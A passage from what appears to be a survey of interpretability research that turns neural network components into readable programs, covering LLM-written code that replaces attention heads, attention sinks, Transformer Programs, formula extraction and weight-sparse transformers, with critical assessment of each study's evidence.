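The procedure is short and the rules form a table. This description is simplified, because some neurons affect the answer only by passing information to later neurons. There are about 500,000 pairs of whole numbers with a sum of at most 1,000, so the table has one rule for roughly every 160 sums. The table is much shorter than a list of every answer, and most of its rules are easy to read, but it is still a very long program for a task that takes only a few lines with the school method.

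A longer program could still be worth having if it explained the model's mistakes, since the school program never makes any. So far, the rules explain them poorly. Nikankin and colleagues expected that the model might fail on prompts to which too few rules apply, but slightly more rules applied to the prompts it got wrong than to those it got right. The total push towards the right answer was a little weaker on the prompts it got wrong. Calculating that push requires the neurons' activations, so someone with only the list of rules could not predict which sums the model would get wrong.

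The shorter accounts do better on this test, although they leave out more of the mechanism. Wen and colleagues' single continuous carry predicts which digits are at risk of error, and the two-step program for months shows which step failed. For addition, at least, a program that describes one or two intermediate variables currently explains more of the model's mistakes than one that lists thousands of neurons.

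## Replacing attention heads in language models with Python code

If a program describes part of a model correctly, the model should keep working when the program runs in place of that part. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tested this on the attention heads of four language models: BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. They had another language model write the programs, which let them cover all 1,664 heads. Each program describes only where one head attends.

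### From attention patterns to code

A head's attention pattern is a table of numbers. Each row shows how the head divides its attention at one token among the tokens it can read from that position, so every row adds up to 1. Hayes and colleagues recorded these patterns on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. For each head, they showed Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, a sample of the numbers and asked it to write a Python function that predicts the whole pattern from the text alone.

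Hayes and colleagues ran each function and compared its output with the head's real attention pattern. They then showed Claude the sentences on which its function had done best and worst, and Claude revised it once. They kept whichever version fit better on new sentences. They needed fewer than 4,000 candidates and spent about $150, or 9 cents for each program they kept.

One of the simplest possible programs makes every token attend to the first one.

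```
def first_token(tokens):
    attention = np.zeros((len(tokens), len(tokens)))
    attention[:, 0] = 1
    return attention
```

Others use grammar. Hayes, Andreas and Li, in *Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments*, an earlier stage of the project, include a program that runs a grammar parser and links each word to the words that depend on it. Its main loop looks roughly like this:

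```
for word in parse(sentence):
    for child in word.children:
        attention[word, child] = 1
        attention[child, word] = 1
```

In "The old dog slept", the program links "slept" with "dog", and "dog" with "The" and "old". It then scales each row to add up to 1.

### Measuring the fit

Hayes and colleagues report the fit as intersection over union (IoU). For every entry in the table, they take the smaller and the larger of the real value A and the predicted value P. They then divide the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones:

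IoU = Σ min(A, P) / Σ max(A, P)

Suppose a head gives three tokens 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 of its attention, and the program gives everything to the first. For each token, take the smaller of the head's and the program's values. These add up to 0.80, and the larger values add up to 1.20, so the IoU is 0.80/1.20, or 67 percent. It would be the same however the head divided the remaining 0.20 among the other tokens.

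For each head, Hayes and colleagues then looked for the best program among all those Claude had written for that model. The main text and the appendix give different averages for these best programs.

| Model | Heads | Program written for that head | Best program, appendix | Best program, main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 46% | 61% | 69% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 28% | 67% | 74% |
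| Llama-3B | 672 | – | – | 79% |

BERT's heads were the hardest to fit. BERT reads text in both directions, whereas the other three models read only from left to right.

Hayes and colleagues suggest that the fit improves with size because heads in larger models are more specialized. This would be very good news for scaling, but the evidence is weak. TinyLlama has almost five times as many heads as GPT-2, so each head's best program was chosen from a pool almost five times as large, which could improve the fit even if the heads were no more specialized. Programs fit the heads Claude wrote them for less well in TinyLlama than in GPT-2. The appendix also describes Llama-3B's scores as moderate compared with GPT-2's, which is hard to reconcile with the averages in the main text.

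For 95.8 percent of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9 percent in TinyLlama, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. The best program was the head's own for six heads in GPT-2 and one in TinyLlama, and we would expect about one in each model if Claude had written the programs without looking at the heads' data. The programs are therefore more like a stock of common patterns to try on every head than explanations of particular heads. The source of a hypothesis doesn't matter if it passes its tests, but one pattern fitting so many heads suggests that much of what it captures is generic.

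### Running the model with programs in place of heads

Hayes and colleagues then replaced real attention patterns with predicted ones while the models ran, starting with the heads that had the best fit. In the best case, replacing 25 percent of a model's heads raised perplexity on the children's stories by 16 percent. A simple positional baseline raised TinyLlama's perplexity by more than 1,000 percent after replacing only 5 percent of its heads. Programs with a higher IoU did less damage, with a rank correlation above 0.9 in every model, so IoU is useful for filtering programs.

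The models also answered multiple-choice questions about science, physical situations and everyday reasoning. Their accuracy stayed about the same until Hayes and colleagues had replaced 30 to 40 percent of the heads. They conclude that their method can "almost completely capture the functional role" of that many heads. Each test had only 200 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points when accuracy is near 50 percent, so the tests could easily miss a small loss.

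As a check, the researchers sorted the programs into six categories and replaced heads with random programs from the wrong category. With 25 percent of heads replaced this way, Llama-3B did little better than guessing.

| Test | Llama-3B with wrong programs | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 28% | 25% |
| PIQA | 48% | 50% |
| SciQ | 32% | 25% |
| ARC-Easy | 26% | about 25% |
| Social IQA | 37% | 33% |
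| COPA | 52% | 50% |

The categories overlapped more than Hayes and colleagues had intended, so some of the wrong programs probably resembled the right ones. The damage was still severe, which shows that the model doesn't work well with just any pattern in these heads.

But a wrong program makes the head copy information that the rest of the model doesn't normally receive from it, and this alone could ruin the answers. Deleting the heads would be a better comparison because it would show what the model loses without them. Some models answered more questions correctly with a few heads replaced, and Hayes and colleagues suggest that this may resemble the effect of removing heads. If a model can answer well without these heads, its good answers don't show that the programs contribute anything.

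### Attention sinks

In GPT-2, programs that attend mostly to the first token fit a substantial share of the heads well, and a model may lose little without such heads. Researchers call a token that draws attention like this an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to it, so it needs a token it can attend to with little effect. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the values heads read from the first token are unusually small, so a head that attends there adds little to the residual stream.

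Attention sinks are very common. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) found that in texts 4,096 tokens long, the first token often received more than half of the last token's attention in every layer except the lowest two. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks help models avoid mixing information from different tokens too much.

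Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, deleted the heads that attended most strongly to the first token. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Share deleted | Perplexity before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 10.2, 11.3 | 64.8%, 64.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 17.3, 19.9 | 64.9%, 64.3% |
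| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 10.2, 13.6 | 71.6%, 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 7.7, 20.6 | 67.3%, 63.1% |

Llama's perplexity more than doubled while its accuracy fell by only four points, so multiple-choice questions can miss a lot of damage. Measured by perplexity, the more sensitive test, replacing heads with programs may well be better than deleting them. Hayes and colleagues report a 16 percent increase, which is smaller than the increase for either model that lost a quarter of its heads here. However, the models and texts were different, so a fair comparison would have to delete and replace the same heads in one model and measure perplexity on the same text.

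A program that sends all attention to the first token can correctly describe an inactive head, but it explains little of what the model does and may be wrong on other text. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) cites an experiment on Llama-2-7B in which the effect of removing a head could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. A head that looks inactive on children's stories could likewise be important when the model processes code.

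Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many heads in Llama-3B attend mainly to the first token but occasionally do something else. Getting these exceptions right raises a program's score only a little. If a head spends 95 percent of its attention on the first token and 5 percent on induction, the four-line program above still has an IoU of 90 percent, even though it leaves out induction.

Benchmarks can also miss such functions. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed heads that seemed redundant for a task and found that the models then reproduced less of their memorised text word for word. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) argues that heads whose attention is stuck on the first token are dormant rather than redundant, because a few minutes of retraining can make them useful again.

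### What stays neural

One set of weights in an attention head determines which tokens it reads, and another determines what it copies from them. The programs replace only the first set, so the head still copies with its original weights. For example, a program might specify that a head attends from a verb to its subject, but not what the head copies from the subject, such as its identity, its gender or whether it is plural.

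The programs also leave every MLP unchanged. The weights that determine where heads attend make up about 11 percent of GPT-2 small, so replacing a quarter of the heads replaces only about 3 percent of the model's weights.

The programs don't explain how heads work together, either. A real induction head relies on what an earlier head has stored. A Python program can search the text for an earlier copy of the current token, so it could predict the induction head's attention perfectly without using the earlier head's output. In the programs that Huang and colleagues extracted from small transformers, by contrast, later lines use variables from earlier ones. Even a perfect program for each of GPT-2's 144 heads would not give a program for the whole model that connects its parts in this way.

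Calling a parser hides more of the computation, because the parser in spaCy, one of the libraries Claude could use, is usually a trained neural network itself. The short loop for grammatical links is a useful hypothesis about what the head tracks, but it doesn't explain how the language model works out the grammar. The parser may also use information that the head doesn't have, because the functions receive the whole sentence while GPT-2 reads only earlier words. A later word can change how the parser analyses an earlier one, which could leak information about the words the model is supposed to predict.

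### Rules for features and neurons

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) describe both where a head attends and what effect this has. They used sparse autoencoders to split the output of each head in GPT-2 small into features, then extracted rules for when each feature is active. They calculated from the head's weights how strongly one input feature attends to another and whether attending to it raises or lowers the output feature.

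They found three kinds of rule. A skip-gram rule depends on two things appearing in order, such as a feature that becomes active at "then" if "If" appeared earlier. An absence rule describes something that stops a feature from becoming active. For example, one feature is active at "com" at the end of a web address unless the text contains "twitter", which draws attention away from the "://". A counting rule depends on how often something occurs, such as a feature that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

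Absence rules are hard to find by reading examples that activate a feature, because the suppressing word is missing from them. To confirm these rules, Friedman and colleagues added that word to the start of texts that normally activate a feature in the first layer. The feature became less active, and adding more copies of the word weakened it further.

About 100 skip-gram rules per feature were enough to describe most features well, though the fit was worse in later layers. With 2,048 features for each of 144 heads, the full description could need up to 29 million rules. In later layers, the rules also refer to features that have no exact definition in terms of tokens. The test was also fairly easy. It compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with random texts that didn't activate it at all, so a rule that wrongly fires on texts similar to the activating ones would rarely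 get a lower score.

For MLP neurons, the best evidence comes from a 25-million-parameter transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from up to four yes-or-no tests of the board, such as whether a square is empty. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

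When Singh and colleagues replaced well-explained neurons with their trees, the model still predicted legal moves accurately. When they deleted the neurons or fixed them at their average values, its performance dropped sharply. The trees therefore reproduce some of what the neurons contribute. But Othello has exact rules, and the trees are given the true state of the board, which the network has to work out from the moves. The trees depend on this outside information much as the grammar programs depend on a parser.

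Descriptions of features in language models are still mostly prose. *NeuronScope* (2026) gives at least five descriptions of a single neuron that responds to programming text, including one for "#" at the start of a comment and another for faulty code. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses a structured notation instead. For example, `[:field color:][:symbol and:][:field color:]` matches "black and white". On features from GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, these descriptions were about as accurate as prose and had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two prose methods. The notation is easier to read and compare than prose, but it isn't a program that could replace the feature, because a language model is still needed to identify colours.

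### Having language models write the hypotheses

Language models have made it cheap to write hypotheses as programs. At 9 cents per program, writing one for every head in a model with 10,000 heads would cost about $900. Models newer than Claude Sonnet 4 could probably write better programs, especially with more than one round of revision.

Hypothesis testing has not improved as much. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) asked language models to explain 84 circuits in small transformers built from RASP programs, so the correct explanations were already known. On a sample of components, hypotheses from the three strongest models nearly always followed from what the models had observed. Their plans for testing those hypotheses were less reliable. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52 percent of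 its attempts to run code succeeded.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without telling it what procedure to follow. It changed something inside the network to test its explanation in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it guessed the task from examples without loading the network. It still identified the task as often as an agent that had to test each hypothesis, so a correct answer doesn't show that the agent tested its explanation.

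Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly described eight of ten components in a natural circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Gemini-3.1-Pro got one right and seven wrong, often because it treated signals that only correlate with the answer as causes.

Language models may also already know published findings. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.1 could list heads in the John and Mary circuit, and their roles, from memory. Hayes and colleagues' prompts name the model and the head, so Claude could have drawn on published descriptions there too. This would make Claude look better at discovering patterns than it is, but a program would still have to predict the real attention to fit.

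Published labels can also be wrong. Earlier researchers described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 varied texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. A one-line program that always predicts attention to the previous token would have exposed the problem when run on those texts.

When hypotheses are easy to generate, the risk of finding a good match by chance also increases. In the study of attention heads, researchers had 704 programs to choose from for each head in TinyLlama. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing the winning program on other kinds of text, such as code or dialogue, and checking that it preserves more of the model's performance than deleting the head would. They still have to choose the texts and work out how the programs for different heads work together.

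## Training models so that their programs can be read

Hayes and colleagues fitted programs to attention heads that nobody had trained to follow a program, and they left most of each model neural. Other researchers restrict a model during training so that they can read a program from it afterwards. This makes it much more likely that the model contains such a program. But the restrictions can make the model worse at its task, and the program describes a model that few people would otherwise use.

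### Transformer Programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained transformers whose residual stream holds a fixed set of named variables. Each component reads particular variables and writes its output to its own slot, as in networks compiled with Tracr. Each component must also implement a simple rule. Most attention heads compare one variable with another and copy a value from the single closest matching position, while others count the matches. Each MLP is a lookup table with two inputs and one output.

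Training adjusts a model in small steps, which all-or-nothing choices don't allow, so each head starts by reading a weighted mixture of the available variables. Training gradually sharpens the mixture until nearly all the weight is on one variable. A converter then keeps the most likely option for each choice and writes the rules as Python `if` statements. The resulting program describes the whole model. Its last step adds up learned scores for each possible answer, using scores stored in a separate table.

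On a toy version of induction, where the model reads "a1b2b2a" and should answer 1, training produced the expected two-step program. On five of seven other algorithmic tasks, with inputs of at most 16 tokens, the programs got more than 99 percent of tokens right. But on larger versions of the tasks, the programs did worse than standard transformers, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

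The main problem seems to be that training can fail to find a correct program even when one exists. A short program can reverse a string of any length, but when Friedman and colleagues trained a two-layer model on this task from random starting points, it got only about 24 percent of tokens right. They then set the attention rules by hand to those of the short program and trained the rest of the model. Two of three runs reached 99.9 percent, and the third reached 81 percent.

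### Results on language tasks

Friedman and colleagues also trained programs to label the names of people, places and organisations in news reports. To keep the program's tables small, they represented each of 10,000 words in the model with four variables, each with 32 possible values. One value of one variable covers the countries "Australia", "France" and "Spain", but another covers the seemingly unrelated words "at", "Saturday" and "match".

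The program scored 76.1 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed names and false alarms. A small standard transformer scored 70.5, and giving each word its most common label scored 66.2. The program used some context. For instance, it was more likely to label a word as a place if the previous word was a preposition such as "at".

The next table shows accuracy on four kinds of text classification. The first column of results is for a simple method that ignores word order.

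| Task | Word counts only | Standard transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 74.8% | 88.6% | 85.6% |
| Positive or negative film review | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 92.6% | 92.3% | 93.0% |
| News topic | 89.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% |

Making the models readable reduced accuracy only slightly here. But using word counts worked almost as well on three of the four tasks, so these results are weak evidence that the design can handle language. None of the tasks involves predicting the next word of ordinary text, which is much harder.

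### Long programs and hidden mistakes

The programs are also long. The best program for reversing a string has 713 lines after automatic pruning, although a person can write the algorithm in three or four lines. A sorting program of about 300 lines uses many heuristics. One of its heads checks the list for a 1 when the model is filling the first places of the answer, and for a 4 when it is filling later ones. Friedman and colleagues suggest reading the programs for harder tasks as collections of understandable features rather than as single algorithms.

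Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, tried to make the programs shorter and more accurate. They changed how training sharpens its choices, gave the counting heads information about position, and let heads blend fixed rules with continuous scores. They also retrained the 2023 design for comparison, and counted 107 to 1,334 lines in its programs for algorithmic tasks, 991 for labelling names, and 1,881 to 5,520 for classifying text. Their own program for classifying questions had 827 lines and 83.6 percent accuracy, compared with 5,520 lines and 84.2 percent for the retrained 2023 design.

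These comparisons are not clear-cut. On one counting task, accuracy rose from 67 to 92 percent, but the original researchers had reported 98 percent for the older design. The line counts may also leave out part of the model. Lai-Dang and colleagues print code for two blended heads as examples. It contains the fixed rules but not the scores or the gate that blends the rules with the scores, so running it might not reproduce what the heads do.

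In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) tested their own version of these changes on ranking symbols by frequency. Their version got an average of 65 percent of tokens right, compared with 82 percent for the 2023 design. They also found that on the counting task, the share of answers the 2023 design got completely right ranged from 32 to 97.5 percent depending on the random starting point, so some reported improvements may be due to chance.

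Their main finding is that token accuracy can make a program look much better than it is, because an answer with one wrong digit is wrong even if the other digits are right. The table shows results for the best models that Lee and colleagues trained using the 2023 design.

| Task | Tokens right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Adding, with letters marking the digits | 92% | 40% |
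| Ranking symbols by frequency | 83% | 16% |
| Adding numbers of one or two digits | 75% | 3% |

Sharpening the choices caused some of the loss in accuracy. During one training run on addition, the model got 90.5 percent of answers right while it could still mix choices, but the Python program extracted at that point got only 14 percent right.

The code did help with a simpler task, counting how often each symbol occurs. One program was right on every test example, but a verifier found that it failed on a list of seven 4s. The code showed that the program counted the 4s correctly but could not answer "seven", because that had never been the right answer in training. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five models. All five then got every one of the 335,922 possible inputs right, a complete check that nobody could run on a language model.

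Harder tasks produced programs that people could run and inspect but not fully understand. The programs for ranking by frequency have more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Lee and colleagues traced one mistake to a component that counted correctly but lowered the right answer's score more than the wrong one's. They could explain individual mistakes this way but did not recover the ranking algorithm.

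### Extracting formulas

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that turns recurrent networks into Python code. A recurrent network reads one item at a time and updates a set of numbers called its hidden state. MIPS first searches for a very small network that does the task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights without changing the outputs, and looks for whole numbers or bits encoded in the hidden states. For example, it can rewrite the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 as 1, 2, 4 and 5, because each is 1.5 times a whole number plus 0.2.

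In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states form four clusters, one for each combination of an output bit and a carry bit. MIPS lists how the two bits change with each new input and searches for the shortest formula that fits the list.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already excluded tasks that the networks could not learn perfectly, so in the other 30, MIPS failed to extract a program from a network that had learned the task. The search also needs much more computation as the number of bits grows. To decide which cluster stands for which bits, MIPS tries every possible assignment, of which there are 24 for two bits and about 21 trillion for four.

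*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Discrete Transformer, which is designed for this kind of extraction. Each variable is a single number at each position. An attention head can only copy a number from one position, and each small MLP combines two numbers into one. As in Transformer Programs, training gradually turns mixtures of options into definite choices.

To read out the program, the researchers check whether each head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window. They use symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs, to describe each MLP. They then put the pieces together. One model had to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits was 1. With two identical heads merged, its program is:

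```
prev   = previous(x)
m      = 3.57 * (prev - 0.41) * (x - 0.41) - 0.61
output = -0.56 * m + 0.17 * x + 0.17 * prev
```

It is hard to see what this does, but multiplying it out gives approximately `x + prev - 2 * x * prev`. If both bits are 1, the result is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, as it should be.

On 24 whole-number tasks from the MIPS benchmark, the extracted programs were perfect on 20, and MIPS was perfect on 21. The Discrete Transformer also worked on five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the motion of a damped spring, which MIPS can't handle. However, Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules don't fit a formula made of standard arithmetic operations. They note that the restrictions limit what the model can compute. A task that combines information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer.

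### Transformers with mostly zero weights

All these designs restrict in advance the kinds of step a program may contain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limit only the number of connections. Gao cited this method as progress towards full understanding. They trained models similar to GPT-2 to predict Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it difficult to spread one concept over many neurons.

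Researchers have to find a program for each behaviour, because training does not produce one here. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that still did the task well with everything else fixed at its average value. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits from ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

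One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and nine connections. As pseudocode, it does roughly this:

```
def closing_quote(tokens):
    weight = [is_quote(t) for t in tokens]     # high for ' and "
    kind   = [quote_type(t) for t in tokens]   # +1 for ", -1 for '
    total  = weighted_average(kind, weight)
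    return '"' if total > 0 else "'"
```

An early-layer MLP computes `is_quote` and `quote_type`, and a later-layer attention head takes a weighted average of `quote_type`. In `print("hello`, almost all the weight goes to the opening double quote, so the average is positive and the model predicts a double quote. The pseudocode doesn't give extra weight to the most recent quotation mark, so a text with an earlier string in the other kind of quotes would be a good further test.

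Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, then checks whether the result is above a threshold. If the model works this way, it should fail on long nested lists. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens scores 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. But if the list has 40 tokens, the score drops to 0.05 and the model should close only one. Gao and colleagues found that the full model does make this mistake on long lists. They also got it to close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list.

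The program predicted mistakes on new kinds of input, which is better evidence than a good fit on the original examples. But the researchers interpreted only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. They acknowledge that full confidence would require a test like causal scrubbing. Some nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in the training data, so the short programs describe single behaviours rather than everything these nodes do.

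### The cost of sparsity

For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the predictions better and the circuits smaller. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

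Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Better methods could reduce this, but the researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones, so they don't expect to train a frontier model this way.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied how much of a sparse model people can read without first choosing a behaviour to study. They removed one MLP weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short Python function to predict where that weight matters. One function checks whether the previous token is a quotation mark and the current one consists of letters.

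To pass the test, a function had to identify the text where the weight mattered. Keeping the weight only in the text the function selected had to recover at least 75 percent of the performance lost by removing it everywhere. Keeping it only in the rest of the text had to recover at most 25 percent. The function also couldn't select more than half of the text, since a function that selected everything would pass trivially.

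On new text, 15 percent of the nonzero weights sampled from the OpenAI model reliably passed the test. In a second sparse model, trained on simple stories, 9.6 percent did, compared with only 1.5 percent in an ordinary model of the same design. Sparse training thus makes individual weights much easier to describe, though most still failed. A successful function describes only when a weight matters, not what the weight does in those cases.

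The second sparse model combines a sparse core with an ordinary, dense output layer. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that this design loses less predictive ability than making the whole network sparse. It might therefore make models readable with a smaller loss in performance, but the output layer would need its own explanation.

### Linking sparse models to ordinary ones

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one to learn about the ordinary one. At each layer, a learned "bridge" translates the ordinary model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. The researchers also ran inputs through part of one model and then switched to the other, training the sparse model so that these combinations would predict the same tokens as the ordinary model.

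They then found a channel in the sparse model that holds the type of quotation mark. They gave the models a string that opened with a double quote, changed the channel as if the string had opened with a single quote, and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model became much more likely to predict a single quote. A similar experiment tested whether a line of code should end in a colon, as `while True` does but `return True` doesn't. That change also had the predicted effect, but the effect was weaker.

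These results support only the claim that the ordinary model has a variable for the type of quotation mark and perhaps one for whether the line needs a colon. They don't show that it computes or uses these variables in the same way as the sparse model. A translated change could also activate a pathway that the ordinary model doesn't normally use, as can happen in distributed alignment search. The experiments covered two tasks and one four-layer model, and Gao and colleagues call them preliminary.

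### Stand-ins and sources of hypotheses

One objection to all this work is that understanding a readable model may not explain the models people use. Restrictions can change which algorithm a model learns, as with the Clock and Pizza networks. Zhang and colleagues show this with a model that outputs the larger of the last two numbers. With MLPs, the model starts with the previous number and, if the current one is larger, adds the difference. Without MLPs, an attention head copies the larger number. Both programs are correct, so we can't tell from them which one an unrestricted transformer would learn.

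The objection doesn't apply if people use the readable model itself. A company that needs to label names in short news reports could run a Transformer Program if the program is accurate enough. This is much less realistic for a general assistant, because sparse models need so much compute and Transformer Programs handle longer inputs poorly. As a middle course, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusals. This would take less compute, but a developer would have to show that the bridge still works in the unusual cases that matter most for safety.

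Readable models seem more promising as a source of hypotheses, because researchers can find ideas in a sparse model for programs they would not have thought to test. Few people would have guessed that a model counts brackets by averaging over the whole text. When Gao and colleagues gave long nested lists to ordinary models of similar ability, they made the same mistake as the sparse model.

This match is encouraging but doesn't prove that the ordinary models use the same program, because other mechanisms could also fail on long lists. A researcher could test this by looking for the average in an ordinary model and running interchange interventions on it. Gao and colleagues hope to train sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and to use the circuits in those models as a guide to larger ones. These circuits would be most useful if sparse and ordinary models often learn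 the same mechanisms, but there is little direct evidence so far that they do.
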